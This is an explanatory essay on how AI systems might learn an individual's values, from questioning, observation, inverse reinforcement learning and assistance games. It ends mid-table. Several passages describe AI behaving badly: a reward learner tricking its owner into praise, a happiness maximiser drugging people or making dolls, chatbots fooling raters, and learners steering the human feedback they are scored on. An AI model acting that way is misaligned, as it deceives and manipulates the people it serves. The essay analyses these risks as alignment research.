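# How an AI could learn one person's values, and when learning them becomes manipulating them

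## What a value-learning AI has to find out about a person

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system, called a value learner, starts out uncertain about what a person values and infers it from evidence. Researchers turned to this approach largely because the older one, in which programmers write down the system's goal in advance, is so hard to do well. But the evidence comes from the person, and gathering it by asking questions, watching or measuring the brain may change the person. If the AI is also scored on satisfying the values it finds, it may score higher by changing those values on purpose.

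### Why learn values instead of writing them down

The term "value learner" comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey started from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Such a system's only goal is to maximise expected reward. People have other goals, so Dewey expected a very capable system of this type to often work against those goals. A value learner can instead learn and maximise a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that nobody gave it at the start, provided its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function.

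Suppose an owner calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner that gets reward whenever it hears the word has an incentive to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about what the owner values, and the word is worthless as evidence if the machine obtained it by trickery. This holds only if the machine correctly understands why the owner says the word, which is a demanding requirement.

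The fullest early statement of the problem is *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The system might understand that its programmers wanted neither without caring what they wanted, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable still use contraceptives.

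A bad goal is hard to fix by patching it each time it goes wrong. Soares describes a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then have a powerful machine bring about as many of them as possible. The easiest way for the machine to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of small dolls that mimic happiness. If the programmers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each ban closes one route, but the machine goes on maximising the same count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. A goal that includes only some of the things people care about leaves the others free to vary, and a strong optimiser will often push those to extremes.

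Programmers can train a system to recognise cats in videos from examples, even though nobody can write down a rule for doing it. Value learning applies the same method to goals. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares it to the way children pick up values as they grow. But Soares points out that a set of examples with happy people rated high and suffering people rated low is also consistent with the doll factory, because nobody would think to include a doll and rate it worthless. The learner would have to notice this gap and ask about it. Even then, it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers could lose interest before it asked whether brains matter.

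### Reward functions, preferences and evidence

Suppose an AI orders lunch for an office worker, who can have a salad or a burger.

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or courses of action, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. If the worker likes salads, hers might give a salad 1 and a burger 0. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define it more generally as a rule that assigns a number to each complete history, which is the whole sequence of the AI's actions and observations. Under that definition, the score can also depend on how the lunch arrived, so a salad that comes after six interruptions to a meeting can score lower than one that comes without interrupting it.

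The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison between two things. When the worker says that she prefers salads, that is her stated preference. She bought a burger on each of the last three days when she ordered for herself, so her revealed preference, the one her choices suggest, is for burgers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, and most now seem to treat a preference as something in the mind. On that view, a choice is only evidence of a preference, and inferring the preference from it requires an assumption about how people choose.

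The most common such assumption in AI research is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

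With this assumption, the AI can learn by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and adjusts each one in proportion to how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were true. Suppose the AI gives "likes salads" and "likes burgers" a 50 percent chance each, the preferred lunch is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. A burger lover then buys a burger about 73 percent of the time, and a salad lover about 27 percent. After the person buys one burger, the AI's probability for "likes burgers" rises to 73 percent. After three in a row, it reaches 95 percent.

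Now the worker says that she prefers salads. Suppose a salad lover would say so nine times in ten, and a burger lover six times in ten, because salads sound virtuous. The AI's belief that she likes burgers then falls only to 93 percent. If both types would say it equally often, the remark carries no information. All these numbers come from the AI's model of the worker rather than from her. If that model is wrong, perhaps because it doesn't account for the canteen having run out of salad, the AI will make confident mistakes.

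What should the AI do while it is still unsure? In an article for the wiki of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, Dewey set out a rule for this. In symbols, the AI picks the action a that maximises

$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, p(C(u) \mid w)$$

Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, and u is a candidate utility function. The last term is the probability that u is correct if the world is w. In Dewey's example, the AI trusts its programmers completely, so the function that ranks cake above death has probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

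The rule makes the AI weigh every possibility it hasn't ruled out by its probability, including unlikely ones. If the lunch AI thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the worker has an allergy and that a burger would score −100, the expected score of ordering a burger falls below zero, and a salad is the better order even though she probably likes burgers. Dewey noted that the rule is vulnerable when the AI can shift these probabilities through its own actions. What the programmers say is part of the world, and the AI's actions help determine what they say.

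Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a score for each option leaves out most of what matters. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of current training methods, in which developers substitute preferences for values and assume that behaviour shows what those preferences are. The substitution does little harm when an AI is predicting familiar lunch orders, but it matters when a new option appears. Two people may both choose salad, one to lose weight and the other to spare animals. If the canteen introduces a rich bean burger, the animal lover may be delighted and the dieter may not, but the AI could not tell from their identical past orders which person is which.

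### Wishes, lasting preferences and basic needs

People value very different kinds of things. Some writers on AI safety have proposed dividing them into three kinds, ranging from momentary wishes through lasting personal preferences to basic needs. The division is only a convenience, and the boundaries are not sharp, but learning about each kind requires different evidence.

A wish for coffee disappears once the coffee arrives. The person knows she wants it, even if she words the request badly, so the AI can work from the request, the setting and perhaps one clarifying question. A lasting preference, such as a taste for collecting seventeenth-century coins, seldom shows in a single request, so the AI needs a record of choices over time or a proper conversation to find it. If the AI gets it wrong, the person is annoyed and can usually say so.

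Basic needs include survival, freedom from pain, housing and health care. People hardly ever mention these, and someone may not notice a need until she has lost the thing that met it, so asking her is a poor method. Experimenting on her is unacceptable. Better evidence comes from general knowledge about people, found in medicine, criminal law and written accounts of what people have long suffered from. An AI should have this knowledge before it begins to study anyone, even though its job is to find out what people value.

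*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith and published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes the values the company intends its AI model Claude to have. It says the model should attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", meaning standards the user takes for granted. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work and does not want it back in a different programming language. The user might not mention the preference about language even if the model asked about her goals, so a learner that relied on questions alone could miss it.

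Under the same document, the model should respect a user's autonomy and care about her wellbeing, which limits what it may do with its conclusions about her. If she wants the bug fixed in a way the model thinks is worse, it can voice its concern but should still try to do it her way. It should also weigh her long-term flourishing against what she wants now. This is the behaviour Anthropic intends, and the company acknowledges that the model may fall short of it.

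### Learning first, or learning while acting

Value learners also differ in timing, and in some designs the AI finishes learning before it acts. The designers collect evidence about people, fit a reward function to it, and only then train a system to maximise that function. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a "very naive" plan of this sort, which was to infer a reward function from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. Because the database already exists, nothing the AI does later can alter it, but any mistake in the reward function also remains. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a utility function good enough for an AI to outdo people at getting what they care about, warns that such a function can stop being valid when circumstances change, and that an AI may start using it too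 early.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots, has roughly three stages. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second system learns a reward function from the ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. These stages are not fully separate, because people are rating the model's own output. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues note in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that fool them, which encourages deception. They add that the method does little to keep a model uncertain about what its user wants, or to make it ask.

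Their alternative is the assistance game, in which learning and acting happen together. A human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but at the start only the human knows what it is. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the block-building game Minecraft, where the human has in mind one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The assistant learns from what the player does. In one episode it builds the walls too high, the player breaks one block, and the assistant removes the rest of the excess. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it.

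*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63 percent of what the best joint strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

Learning while acting lets a person correct the AI as it goes, but it can also give the AI an incentive to influence what the person says. Armstrong and colleagues observe that when an AI learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target of optimisation. The Minecraft game avoids this problem because the house is chosen before play begins and nothing the assistant does can make the player want a smaller one. Outside the game, people do change their minds, sometimes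 because of what an assistant has just told them.

### When measuring changes the person

Asking a person about her values can change them far more than a thermometer changes the temperature of the water it measures. If the AI asks the office worker whether she would give up burgers for the sake of animals, she may think about it for the first time and form a view she did not have that morning. Forbidding the AI to affect her would not solve this, because, as Soares remarks, any question to a person affects that person somehow. It is also not always clear what an accurate answer would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection could fill in only one way from gaps that it could fill in several. If the worker's view of animals and burgers is a gap of the second kind, her answer may depend on how the AI asked the question, and she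 had no earlier answer for it to match.

How serious this is depends on how the AI gets its evidence. It can ask the person questions or offer them choices, and treat the replies as stated preferences. It can watch what the person does in everyday life and infer revealed preferences. Or it could try to measure the brain activity that goes with wanting something, without waiting for the person to speak or choose.

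## Learning by asking questions

The most direct way for an AI to find out what someone values is to ask her. But every question takes up her time, and many answers wouldn't change what the AI does next. The AI therefore needs a way to decide which questions to ask, and when to stop asking and act.

### What a question is worth

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have judged a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer can be expected to improve the decision that follows it. In symbols, the value of a question q is

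$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here y is the answer, a is an action the AI could take, and u(a) is what that action is worth to the person. The first term is the expected value of acting after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected value of acting now.

Suppose an AI is booking a holiday for a woman who likes either quiet or company. It can choose between two holidays, and it assigns a higher probability to her liking quiet.

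| | She likes quiet (0.6) | She likes company (0.4) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Holiday B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

If the AI doesn't ask, it should book A, which has an expected value of 6.8. If it asks whether she likes quiet or company, and her answer is perfectly reliable, it can book A for quiet and B for company. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the question is worth 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8.

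Now suppose her answer is right only 80 percent of the time. She says "quiet" with probability 0.56, which raises the AI's belief that she likes quiet to about 86 percent. The AI then books A and expects 8.86. She says "company" with probability 0.44, which raises its belief that she likes company to about 73 percent. It then books B and expects 7.36. The average over both answers is 8.2, so the question is now worth 1.4. At 60 percent reliability the question is worth nothing, because even the answer "company" would give the AI no reason to switch from A.

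The AI therefore has to know how reliable the answers are. If it treated an 80 percent reliable answer as perfect, it would still book the same holidays, but it would put her to as much as 2.8 worth of trouble to answer a question worth half that.

A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces the AI's uncertainty most. Suppose the AI also has no idea whether she prefers the coast or the mountains. By the usual measure, a reliable answer to that question carries slightly more information than a reliable answer about quiet and company, because the AI is less sure about it to begin with. But if both holidays are on the coast, the answer doesn't help choose between them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and offers a method for language models that uses the value of information instead.

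The REVOIR system starts from an ambiguous request. A language model generates several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The system then simulates asking a question and getting a reply under each interpretation, and estimates how good its next action would be after each reply. It subtracts the burden on the user of reading and answering the question, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

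An AI can also learn by acting, if the user can correct the result. Suppose the woman can swap holiday A for B afterwards, but swapping reduces the holiday's value to her by 1. Booking A straight away then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Asking her a perfectly reliable question first, which reduces the value by 0.5, gives 9.1, so the AI does slightly better by booking first. If the booking is final, the AI should ask before it books.

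In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that is useful only when combined with a second one.

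*Act or Clarify?* (2026) analyzes the same choice using expected regret, the loss a person can expect from acting now instead of with full knowledge. In the holiday example, booking A loses 7 if the woman likes company, so the expected regret is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is also the value of a perfectly reliable answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses the value of information in training, so that assistants learn to ask questions without requiring more effort than users are willing to give.

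All of these calculations assume that being asked does not change what the woman wants. A later section takes up cases where it does.

### Interviews by language models

In the holiday example, the AI only had to work out whether the woman liked quiet or company. With a real person, an AI may not have considered the possibility that matters most, and a fixed list of questions would miss it. Language models can instead ask open-ended questions and follow up on the replies.

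An early test, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), compared several ways of getting 388 people to specify what they wanted. It covered which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants spent five minutes answering open-ended questions from GPT-4, answering yes-or-no questions from it, or judging examples it made up. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. Each participant then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from what that person had provided.

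The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the researchers also took speed into account. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, particularly on the ethics of stealing bread. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

People's own descriptions could be misleading. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. An example can remind people of exceptions they would not think of while writing a rule.

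Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had shifted people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers between people who had been interviewed and people who had written a paragraph, and saw no difference. This is somewhat reassuring about a five-minute interview, but the comparison would miss an effect that moved some people towards "yes" and as many others towards "no".

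Companies now run such interviews on a far larger scale. Anthropic first tested its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals, including 1,000 from the general workforce and 125 scientists. Claude interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to their replies. It then looks for common themes, which human researchers help check. In December 2025, Anthropic used the tool for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study of Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages.

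According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people took part in the survey within a week. The interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered, and what scared them. Claude sorted their wishes into categories based on what they said AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Only 1 percent did not describe a wish. Because all the participants already used Claude, the results may not hold for people who avoid AI. The categories also leave out much of the detail an assistant would need to serve any one participant.

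### Telling a value from a preference

A person asked what she values may reply with a goal, a rule or a slogan. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) describes an interview for getting from such replies to her values. The interview starts from what Edelman calls attentional policies, the things a person habitually looks for when she chooses. For example, when deciding what to say to colleagues, one person looks for something witty, while another looks for the most precise wording.

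The interview goes roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer asks what the person pays attention to in situations that often come up in her life. If she says she tries to be open with friends, the interviewer asks about recent chances to be open, including ones she passed up, and about situations where she would not try. Someone who really follows the policy can describe both in detail.
2. The interviewer asks why the policy is wise. A driver watches the road for one reason, which is to avoid a crash. Someone who has become more honest with friends tends to give several loosely connected reasons, and to feel that she is still discovering others.
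3. The interviewer asks her to imagine that those reasons no longer apply, or that a clone could do the job for her. The driver would happily stop watching the road. The honest friend would want to go on being honest herself.
4. The interviewer asks where her attention goes while she follows the policy. If she keeps checking whether it is producing some result, she probably follows it for the sake of that result.

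Edelman counts a policy as a value when the person sees it as part of living well or of a good friendship, not only as a means to something else. A preference may or may not express a value. Edelman's example is Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way to feed her children, and adds that she believes in taking responsibility for her family.

To find out whether Janet's choice expresses responsibility, the interviewer first checks that responsibility is one of her values, then asks what other options she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, Edelman expects her to have considered a wide variety. If she was looking for any job that would feed the family, her options would be narrower, and the choice would be better evidence of her situation than of her values. This last test seems weak. A parent who cares deeply about responsibility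 may have considered few jobs because few were available.

Edelman reports that the signs of a value almost always occur together, but the draft includes no data to support this, and its appendix has only a placeholder for the promised interview transcript. Edelman also concedes that the method requires more introspection and eloquence from people than recording their purchases does, and that its results are harder to verify.

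*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) later automated a version of this interview with GPT-4. The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three contentious requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. When a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing lay behind it, when the participant had last acted on it, or whom they admired for living by it. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.

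97 percent of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". 89.1 percent felt that the process had represented them well, and people whose first reply was ideological were as satisfied as the rest. This is good evidence that people recognise themselves in the cards, but weaker evidence that the cards describe how they choose, since people may also accept a description because it is flattering and well written. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them, so the interview may have helped to form some of the values it recorded.

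### Simulating a person from her answers

Once an AI has interviewed someone at length, it can try to answer further questions on her behalf. If it does this well, it needs to ask her much less.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI with a synthetic voice interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society and following up on their answers. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, and repeated it two weeks later. In a 2026 revision, the researchers gave each person's interview to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer the survey as that person.

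| How the answers were predicted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics (such as age and race) | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not always give the same answers two weeks later, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the consistency figure in the last row. The 2024 version of the study reported 85 percent after this adjustment. Always picking the most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, scores about 75 percent on the same measure, so the interview adds nine or ten points. Much of that gain remained when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, with accuracy falling only to 67.1 percent.

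*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, putting the same questions to the participants and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748 on average. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

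The full twins were better at telling people apart, though still not good at it. Their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with the people's answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic versions. Twins can also rank people correctly and still be wrong about each of them. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but both answers are a point too high. Someone studying a population may care mainly about the order. An assistant that serves one person gains little from knowing that she feels this more than her neighbour, because it needs to know how strongly she feels it.

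The two studies differ in how close their test questions were to the material about each person. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested many new situations, such as whether a person would accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did little better in their tests, which suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the choice of model. An AI acting for someone will often face new situations, so Peng and colleagues' less encouraging results may better predict how well it would do.

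*InterviewSim* (2026), which builds simulations from public interview archives, notes that the field still lacks datasets and agreed tests for simulating real individuals at scale.

### Hypothetical questions and real choices

Park and colleagues also had their participants make choices that, unlike survey answers, involved real money. The participants played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. Simulations built from interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as simulations built from demographics (0.27) or guessing the average choice (0.28). The simulated players acted more like people trying to maximise their earnings than the real players did.

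Economists have long studied a related gap, called hypothetical bias, between what people say they would choose and what they do choose. People usually overstate how much they would pay, especially for things that seem virtuous.

Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, used snacks to measure the gap between hypothetical and real choices. They invited 365 people to a laboratory in mid-afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and divided them into groups. One group decided whether to buy each of 189 snacks at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that one of these decisions, picked at random, would be carried out. Another group answered the same questions knowing that none of their decisions would be carried out.

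On average, people said they would buy a snack 31 percent of the time, but they actually bought one 24 percent of the time. They also exaggerated how much the price mattered. Raising it from 25 to 75 cents cut hypothetical purchases by 15.9 percentage points and real purchases by only 7.5.

One remedy is to change the question. Some researchers read people a script urging them to treat the choice as real, ask how certain they are, or have them swear an oath to be honest. In the snack experiment, such a script made the estimate of price's effect less accurate, at 18.8 points. Asking people what others like them would do brought the estimate down to 9.1 points, close to the truth, but those answers tracked real purchases less well from snack to snack. Bernheim and colleagues therefore think the improvement was an accident, with one error partly cancelling another.

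Their own remedy is to leave the question alone and correct the answers afterwards. In the snack experiment, this took three steps:

1. They took real purchases of each snack at only one of the two prices, as if a shop had never tried the other.
2. They fitted a line relating real purchases to hypothetical ones across all the snacks. Its slope was about a half, so a snack with ten points more hypothetical demand had about five points more real demand.
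3. They used the line to convert the hypothetical answers at both prices into predicted purchases, and took the difference.

This gave an estimated price effect of 7.9 points, close to the true 7.5. Versions that combined several kinds of hypothetical question gave estimates between 7.1 and 8.1. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices can be used to predict real ones well, even though they are inaccurate when taken at face value.

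The correction works only if the relationship between answers and choices stays the same in the new situation. One estimate used real purchases at the low price only and predicted the effect of the high price from what people said they were willing to pay. It came to 14.7 points, almost twice the true figure. Few snacks in the low-price data had the low levels of stated demand that were common at the high price, so the estimate extrapolated beyond the data.

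An AI that serves one person faces a further difficulty, because the snack correction predicts what share of a group will buy each item, and errors in individual answers can average out across a group. An earlier version of the work, *Do Hypothetical Choices and Non-Choice Ratings Reveal Preferences?* (Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2013), cites evidence that corrections fitted to individuals do not transfer reliably from one kind of good to another. An assistant could compare what someone says about snacks with what she buys, but that would tell it little about how to adjust her answer to a question about moving abroad.

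### What correct predictions show about values

If a simulation predicts someone's answers much better than guessing the most common answer would, it has probably picked up something about her in particular, and it can spare her some questions. But it also reproduces any errors in her answers. A perfect simulation of the people who answered hypothetical questions about snacks would predict demand of 31 percent, but real demand was 24 percent.

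An AI could predict a person's choices correctly without knowing what she values. It might be certain that Janet will take a soul-crushing job, but not know whether she wants that kind of work or has no other way to feed her children. If it concluded that she liked such jobs, it would look for more of them. To serve her better, it would need to know what she would choose if she had more options, which she may only be able to guess.

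Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They propose, among other things, adding a record of what a person does, such as her everyday computer use, collected with her consent.

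## Learning by watching what a person does

An AI that watches a person doesn't have to interrupt her with questions, and it sees what she chooses when something is at stake. But it doesn't see her reasons, so it has to infer what she wanted from what she did.

### Working backwards from choices

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote about the problem in 2000, they had in mind modelling how people and animals learn and giving a machine a reward function to act on. A machine that copied the person instead could never do better than she does, and it might not know what to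 do in a situation she had never faced.

Suppose an AI is watching a woman who either goes for a run each morning or stays in bed. It could proceed as follows:

1. It lists what each option brings. A run brings exercise and cold air, and staying in bed brings sleep and warmth.
2. It sets up candidate reward functions, which give different weights to exercise, sleep and warmth.
3. It assumes a rule for how her choices follow from her wants.
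4. It uses Bayesian updating, as in the lunch example, to shift its belief towards the candidates that best fit the choices it has seen.

For the third step, early methods assumed that a person's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Most later methods use the Boltzmann rule described in the first section, which allows for mistakes. With two options, it becomes

$$P(\text{bed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U_{\text{bed}} - U_{\text{run}})}}$$

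Suppose the woman stays in bed on 90 of 100 mornings. The formula gives 90 percent when β times the difference in utility is about 2.2. If β is 1, staying in bed is worth 2.2 more to her than running. If β is 2, which means she chooses more reliably, the difference is only 1.1. Her choices fit both values of β equally well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong guess about β only rescales the reward function, so the AI would still rank her options correctly. The mistake would matter if the AI had to weigh her preference against someone else's.

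If she stayed in bed on all 100 mornings, the AI would learn that she prefers bed but not by how much, because it can infer the strength of a preference only from how often she goes against it. It also wouldn't know whether she stayed for the sleep or the warmth, though watching her in summer might settle that.

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, but many are not. Suppose she sets an alarm every evening because she wants to run in the morning, but nearly always stays in bed when it rings. The rule would count each of those mornings as more evidence that she likes staying in bed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose by the assumed rule, the method still produces a reward function, but it may not be theirs. Some researchers have therefore built particular weaknesses into the rule, such as giving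 too much weight to the near future, and inferred them along with the person's preferences. This required the researchers to decide which tendencies count as weaknesses.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI cannot work out from behaviour alone which of a person's choices are mistakes. They described a person as a reward function R, which represents her wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An explanation fits if p applied to R gives the behaviour the AI observes. They also assumed that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer could not help.

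At least three very different explanations then fit the woman who stays in bed:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | How an AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | To stay in bed | Takes the best option | Keep the house quiet |
| Always errs, with reward −R | To get up and run | Takes the worst option | Get her out of bed |
| Fixed habit, with zero reward | Nothing | Does the same whatever the reward | It can't, since nothing matters to her |

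All three predict the same behaviour. Every reward function fits that behaviour if the AI pairs it with a suitable planner. So whatever the AI does, some reward function that it cannot rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and showed that this doesn't help:

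- Any explanation that fits is enough to reproduce the woman's behaviour, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour.
- A few extra lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, the program gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and then has her choose the highest score.
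- All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so even a sensible account of her wants is about as simple as its opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a strange one in which the sensible account was very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is longer than the three in the table, because it would have to include every bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

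To break the tie, someone has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For the woman in bed, one might be that her plans in the evening reflect her wants better than her choices when half asleep. The AI cannot learn this by watching her. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem either, because speech is also behaviour, and the AI must assume something about how her words relate to her wants.

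People must supply these assumptions, which they already use to judge one another. Their judgements often agree, which suggests that they share many assumptions. But the judgements also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so designers who rely on them have to decide whose judgements to use. Armstrong later proposed starting from partial preferences, the comparisons people make inside their own mental models (described in a later section).

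In practice, nobody seriously believes that a person always does the opposite of what she wants, and assuming she is even mildly competent rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified tasks. Cases where reasonable people disagree about what a person wants are harder. For example, they may disagree about whether a smoker wants the next cigarette or is failing to quit.

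They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning differ. An AI that could see those steps might be able to tell which explanation is true, provided it understood what each step meant.

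### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI observes a person from outside. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults with this. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to correct by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising her reward. Second, the method assumes she acts as if she were alone, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her might also show it where she keeps the spare coffee, or explain what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

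They proposed treating the situation as an assistance game, the kind of game introduced in the first section. The shared reward depends on a quantity θ, which describes what the person wants and which only she knows. She and the robot see each other's actions, and both know how probable each value of θ was at the start. The best pair of strategies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)\right]$$

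Here s is the state of the world at time t, the two a's are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ determines how much weight later rewards get.

In their main example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Suppose also that the robot assumes she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment.

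| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

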